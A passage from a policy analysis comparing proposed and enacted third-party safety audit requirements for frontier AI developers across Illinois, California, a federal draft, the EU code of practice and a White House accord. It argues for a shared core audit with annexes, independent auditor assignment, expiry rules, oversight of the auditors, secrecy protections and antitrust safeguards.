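| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; the fee can't depend on the result | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California's two laws | No operational or management dependence; no job-seeking with the auditee during the audit | No right of access in SB 813 | The auditee |
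| Great American AI Act | Auditor must prove independence from the AI industry | Unredacted materials, records, staff and systems | CAISI in full; state attorneys general who ask |
| EU code of practice | No financial, operational or management dependence | Enough access to test the model properly | The EU's AI Office; a public summary where needed |
| White House accord | Undefined | None reported | The board committee |

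These audits would require different judgments. In Illinois, the auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law and with its own framework. A developer that promises little and keeps its promises could pass, much as PIP satisfied its certifier with tidy paperwork. Under the federal draft, the auditor must also judge whether the framework is good enough, which the draft defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. That judgment would be more useful to the public but much harder to make, because two honest auditors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its benefits justify a small chance of disaster.

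As written, the Illinois law does not give state officials a clear right to an unredacted report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. State officials can ask for access, but the developer may redact their version on the same grounds, such as trade secrets and cybersecurity. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

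### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The accord set no dates at first, but the companies agreed to several after a meeting with the White House's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have formed an internal safety team, hired an external auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

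When Stan's report appeared on 6 December, the six companies still had 25 days to meet their commitment to hire auditors, and it wasn't clear whether any had done so. They have no deadline for finishing an audit. They may also hire their auditors a month before the standards exist, which is awkward, though the auditors could use that month to object to standards that nobody could test.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore hire a firm that helped design its controls, another could hire a tough outside team, and both would have kept their promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind and would probably gain business from stricter rules on who qualifies, but her complaint is correct. Because the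 accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, a company might even count an organisation that already tests its models as its auditor or evaluator.

### Whether one report can satisfy another demand

Only Illinois and California have clauses that let one report or legal regime stand in for another, and both are narrow.

In Illinois, a developer can comply with the state law by complying with a federal law that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The federal law must require audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and its rules on reporting safety incidents must be equivalent to the state's or stricter. This provision doesn't cover the laws of other states or the EU. The accord could hardly qualify, because it doesn't legally require audits.

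Even the Great American AI Act might not qualify in its June form. Its audits are more frequent and more thorough than those in Illinois, but it gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while Illinois gives them 72 hours. But the draft counts more events as incidents, so the agency would have to decide whether the two sets of rules are equivalent overall. The question may never arise, because the draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models specifically. States could still regulate what happens once a model is on the market. The Illinois law covers both stages, and courts would probably have to decide which parts survived.

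California's clause has a broader aim. The agency must try to avoid duplicate work, for example by accepting reports prepared for "substantially similar requirements". But the clause applies only "for purposes of this section", which deals with how the state designates auditors. If California later made audits compulsory, legislators would need to include a similar clause in the new law.

Even without such a clause, a company can still use one audit for several purposes if it designs the audit to meet every requirement. Illinois law makes its duties cumulative, so an audit done for someone else doesn't excuse a developer from the audit the state requires. But the law doesn't prevent the developer from giving the same auditor's report to a federal regulator, a board committee and the EU's AI Office. The auditor would have to meet the strictest rule on each point, and from 2029 would have to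 be on California's register for any work the register covers.

### A common core with annexes

If one developer had to satisfy Illinois law, a federal law like the draft, the EU code and the accord, most of the audit work would overlap. Every auditor would want to know which models the company has, including those it uses only internally, who can access the model weights, whether staff followed the safety framework, how the company handled alarms and incidents, and what its tests for dangerous capabilities showed.

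Each demand would also get an annex. The Illinois annex would cover the company's public statements and its reasons for redactions. The federal annex would contain the judgement on benefits and risks. The EU annex would cover harmful manipulation of people, which the EU's code includes among the risks to assess but Illinois does not. The accord's annex would be a report to the board on whether the accord's controls work.

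Suppose a separate audit for each demand took 40 person-months, of which 35 were spent on the common questions. Four such audits would take 160 person-months. One core audit with four annexes would take 55, plus perhaps one month for each recipient to evaluate it, which would save 63%. If only half of each audit were common, the saving would fall to 35%. Legislators therefore affect the total work a good deal when they choose whether to copy one another's definitions.

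The nearest model is the medical device regulators' single audit, in which each task refers to a shared quality standard or a national rule. But that programme started from a long-established international standard, and auditors of AI developers have none. Much of an Illinois audit would test a company against a document it wrote itself. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that there is little expert agreement on which risks matter most or how they might arise.

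The core also has to be broad enough to be worth sharing. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites a 2021 New York City law on audits of hiring software, which seems to have been too narrow to change how employers behaved. The Illinois law could leave a similar gap because it defines a frontier model by computing power. If a company's most capable model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the law would not treat it as a frontier model. A shared audit should cover every model above a certain level of capability, however the company trained it.

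### Who commissions, pays for and assigns the audit

A standing body with seats for regulators, insurers, business customers and independent experts should commission the audit. Drug makers that pool an audit sign a joint contract beforehand, and this body would sign one for a much larger group. But a developer's thousands of customers can't negotiate the audit's scope with one another, as ten drug makers can, so they would depend on a few representatives whom most of them never chose.

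Developers could start without a new law. Illinois requires a developer to "retain" an auditor but doesn't say how it must choose one, so a developer could promise to hire whichever qualified firm the body assigns. The six signatories of the accord could do this by the end of the year, but they have little reason to give up choosing their own auditors unless insurers, large customers or legislators press them.

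The money could come from a levy on developers. Illinois already plans to charge each large developer a share of the state's cost of administering the law, and an audit fund could do the same. If the core, the annexes and some repeat tests cost $2 million a year, a developer with the minimum revenue of $500 million would pay 0.4% of its revenue. In Rx-360, the customers pay, which is safer in principle, but this works because each sponsor has a legal duty to check its supplier. Most firms that build on an AI model have no such duty and would leave others to pay.

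The body would pay a fixed fee whatever the auditor found. It would assign the auditor at random from the firms qualified in each speciality, as in Gujarat. Assignments should last about three years, since an auditor needs months to learn how a frontier developer works. A developer could object to an auditor with a real conflict of interest, but the body would decide. Rx-360 assigns auditors too, but from a much larger pool of qualified people.

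### Full and short reports

The auditor should send the full report directly to regulators and write a shorter one for customers. Under the Illinois law, the developer prepares the public summary and chooses what to emphasise, although misleading statements are illegal. The federal draft keeps the audit report confidential, so customers such as banks and hospitals would not see it.

The short report would list:

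- the models and versions examined, and what nobody examined
- the length of the audit, who paid and who had worked with the developer before
- each serious finding, with a grade and whether the developer has fixed it
- the reason for each omission, and the auditor's opinion on whether it changes the picture
- the date or event on which each conclusion expires

Much of this list comes from what the EMA expects of an audit report on a drug ingredient factory. The EMA expects drug makers to read the whole report, but an AI developer's customers could not safely do so, because a reader might learn how to cause a disaster from a report on a model's safeguards. A factory report may contain trade secrets but seldom poses that risk. Banks and insurers that need more detail could send a few people to read the full version under supervision, with security rules like those Illinois lets developers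 impose on auditors.

### When the model changes

A frontier developer changes its models far faster than a factory changes its process, so a shared report needs rules for when it expires.

Drug makers deal with a similar problem by checking the factory and each batch separately. An audit of the factory may stay valid for three years, but a qualified person still has to certify each batch before its release. An AI audit could likewise have two parts. Findings about the company, such as how it protects its weights, would stay valid for a year. Findings about a model would expire when the developer changed the weights, removed a safeguard or gave the model new tools. The auditor would then do a short check on the new version.

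Repeating a core audit of 35 person-months for each of ten versions in a year would take 350 person-months. Doing the core audit once and adding a check of two person-months for each version would take 55 person-months. Desai notes that the joint offering from the accountants' institute and AIUC already requires tests of AI agents every quarter. That is still a long time for a product that changes every few weeks.

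The comparison has a serious flaw, because a new AI model can have abilities that no previous model had, while a laboratory tests each drug batch against a specification that hardly changes. In the heparin case, contaminated batches passed the standard tests because those tests were not designed to detect the new contaminant. The person doing the short check on an AI model must therefore also look for things that are not on the list.

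Someone must also decide when a change is big enough to matter. Illinois lets developers set their own test for when a model counts as substantially modified, which gives them a reason to describe changes as small. The federal draft gives more of this responsibility to the auditor, who would have seven days to tell CAISI after determining that new information, new abilities or changes to a model had made an earlier finding invalid. The developer would then have a week to respond, and the auditor would say whether the response was adequate. This is the best rule in any of these texts on when findings expire. It works only if the auditor learns of the change, so developers should have to report every new version to the auditor before using it, even internally.

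### One missed defect, thousands of customers

Suppose 1,000 firms buy from 100 suppliers, with ten firms per supplier, and each supplier has an independent 10% chance of a serious defect that its auditor missed. On average, 100 firms are exposed, and the number almost never exceeds 200. Now suppose all 1,000 firms buy from a single AI developer with the same 10% chance. The average is still 100, but there is now a 10% chance that all 1,000 firms are exposed at once.

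The second situation is worse, even though the average is the same. When ten drug makers lose one ingredient supplier, others may be able to fill the gap, but banks, hospitals and ministries that all depend on the same faulty model fail together and have few alternatives. The model may also harm people who never used it, for example by helping someone make a weapon.

A second audit is therefore worth paying for where the possible harm is greatest, probably for weapons, large cyberattacks, theft of model weights and loss of control over a model. The second team should use different methods and should not see the first team's conclusions until it has finished. If the second audit cost $1 million and 2,000 firms relied on it, each firm's share would be $500. A developer's customers could easily justify that cost together, whereas a single drug maker could rarely justify a second audit of one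 factory.

Drug regulators do something similar when they insist on inspecting a factory themselves after it has failed an inspection. They wait for a failure because they have thousands of sites to cover and most defects there harm a limited number of patients. Frontier developers are few enough that auditors need not wait for a failure. It would still be hard to find a second team whose blind spots differ from the first's, particularly if both use the same AI models to read the evidence.

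### Somebody to check the auditors

None of the laws now in force creates a body that routinely re-examines finished AI audits, as the PCAOB does for audits of listed companies. Illinois requires auditors to be competent but doesn't assign anyone to check their competence. California's agency will be able to investigate auditors and remove them from the register, mainly in response to complaints or misconduct. Without routine checks, a bad audit that draws no complaints could go unnoticed for years.

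The federal draft comes closest. CAISI could read any full report and the evidence behind it, order another audit to reproduce the findings, and revoke the licence of an auditor that had approved models that turned out to be unsafe. With these powers, CAISI could act much like the PCAOB. But the draft's audit rules would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. The draft would also fund supervision partly through fees on auditors. If only two or three firms held licences, those fees would either be very high or pay for very little, so a levy on developers makes more sense.

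A proper overseer would choose which audits to reopen without warning the auditor, repeat the most important tests, plant known flaws to see whether auditors find them, and publish a grade for each firm. The device regulators do some of this, but they supervise 15 firms and can more easily do without one. An overseer of AI audits with only three firms might hesitate to exclude any. It should also be able to remove individual auditors or stop a firm from auditing in one speciality, so that it has a penalty it is willing to use.

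On the other hand, the overseer could inspect every audit of a frontier developer, which the PCAOB could never do for listed companies. It would still need protection from politics, since the PCAOB's budget and leadership changed sharply in 2025. A levy fixed by law would help protect the budget but not appointments.

### Few clients and few auditors

An auditor with only three possible clients may become too friendly with all of them, whoever pays. Random assignment and a common fund weaken the financial motive, but the auditor's staff may still hope to work for a developer. An earlier version of California's AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit, according to CalMatters. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The body that assigns auditors could restore the 12-month rule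 in its contracts.

How much a developer gains from a clean report matters too. An early version of SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption of reasonable care in injury lawsuits. Developers would then have had a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

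The federal draft has a different flaw, which is that it protects auditors from most lawsuits. A licensed auditor could be sued over a catastrophe caused by a model it had approved only for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious injury, and the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. The drafters may have feared, reasonably, that no firm would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt it. But Reynolds and Francis attributed accounting offices' strictness towards large clients partly to the risk of lawsuits. Capping damages instead would keep some of that pressure, and the fund could help pay for insurance.

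The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. In the earlier illustration, four separate audits of each of the accord's six signatories would take 960 person-months a year, or 80 people working full-time. A shared core would reduce this to 330 person-months, or about 28 people. Sharing would therefore partly relieve the shortage by leaving some of the field's few hundred specialists free to act as second auditors, work for the overseer or do research.

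Critics also doubt that auditors have solid standards to audit against. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because the field lacks objective standards for judging auditors, according to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on public meetings. She represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but her point about standards is fair, and a badly designed register could make weak audit firms look officially approved. Legislators could start with the parts of the audit that need little new science, such as checking who has access to the weights and whether the incident log matches the security system's records. They could add the rest as methods improve.

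California's partial exemption for licensed accountants may quickly bring in more auditors. Accountants know how to collect evidence and resist a client's pressure, but few can tell whether a model has a hidden ability. Desai, whose firm stands to gain, argues that an audit needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. Mixed teams seem sensible, and junior auditors could learn by working on them.

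### Secrecy

Developers have good reasons to guard what an auditor would see. A shared audit lets fewer outsiders see it, but it also puts the most sensitive facts about several companies in one firm's files. Anyone who broke into those files might learn the weak points of every frontier developer. California could suspend an auditor's designation for lapses in cybersecurity, among other grounds, and the overseer should test auditors for such lapses.

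Some protections would make supervision impossible. Illinois allows a developer to restrict how auditors take notes, copy documents and keep materials. If the auditor keeps no records, nobody can later check whether the evidence supported its conclusions. The federal draft requires both sides to keep the supporting materials for at least five years. A workable compromise would be to store the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises, in a sealed system that the developer can't alter and the overseer can open. Drug auditors seldom need such a system, because a stolen audit file on a tablet factory is mostly useful to a competitor.

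Sharing full reports between countries would take longer, since it would probably require new laws like the one the FDA needed. Until governments agree on terms, the same auditor could send a copy to each of them.

### Competition law

Audits that competitors organise together can break competition law, and a recent lawsuit gives AI companies reason to worry. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Eleven days later, executives of the four companies signed an accord under which the companies will meet regularly to set safety standards.

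Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business group, and its survey does not show how a court would rule, but the scheme should be legal without a waiver or exemption.

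The FTC staff's letter to Rx-360 is a useful precedent. A shared AI audit could meet much the same conditions if the auditor keeps each developer's plans from the others and every customer decides alone what to do about a bad report. An agreement on how to test a model for dangerous abilities is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on when to release the model.

The comparison with Rx-360 fails because its members are customers of the companies they audit, while the developers in the accord are rivals. If the developers jointly set a flat fee for audits, an audit firm could accuse them of price fixing, and if they jointly chose the approved auditors, a firm they left out could accuse them of a boycott. A public agency or an independent body should therefore set the fee and approve the auditors, using published criteria and allowing appeals. California's working groups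 on audit standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, but a state agency will convene them, which probably makes them legally safer than private meetings.

The body that commissions the audits could also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion before it collects any money. Rx-360 got its answer 15 months after its launch meeting. At that pace, a body that began work in January 2027 would get one by spring 2028, a few months after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.
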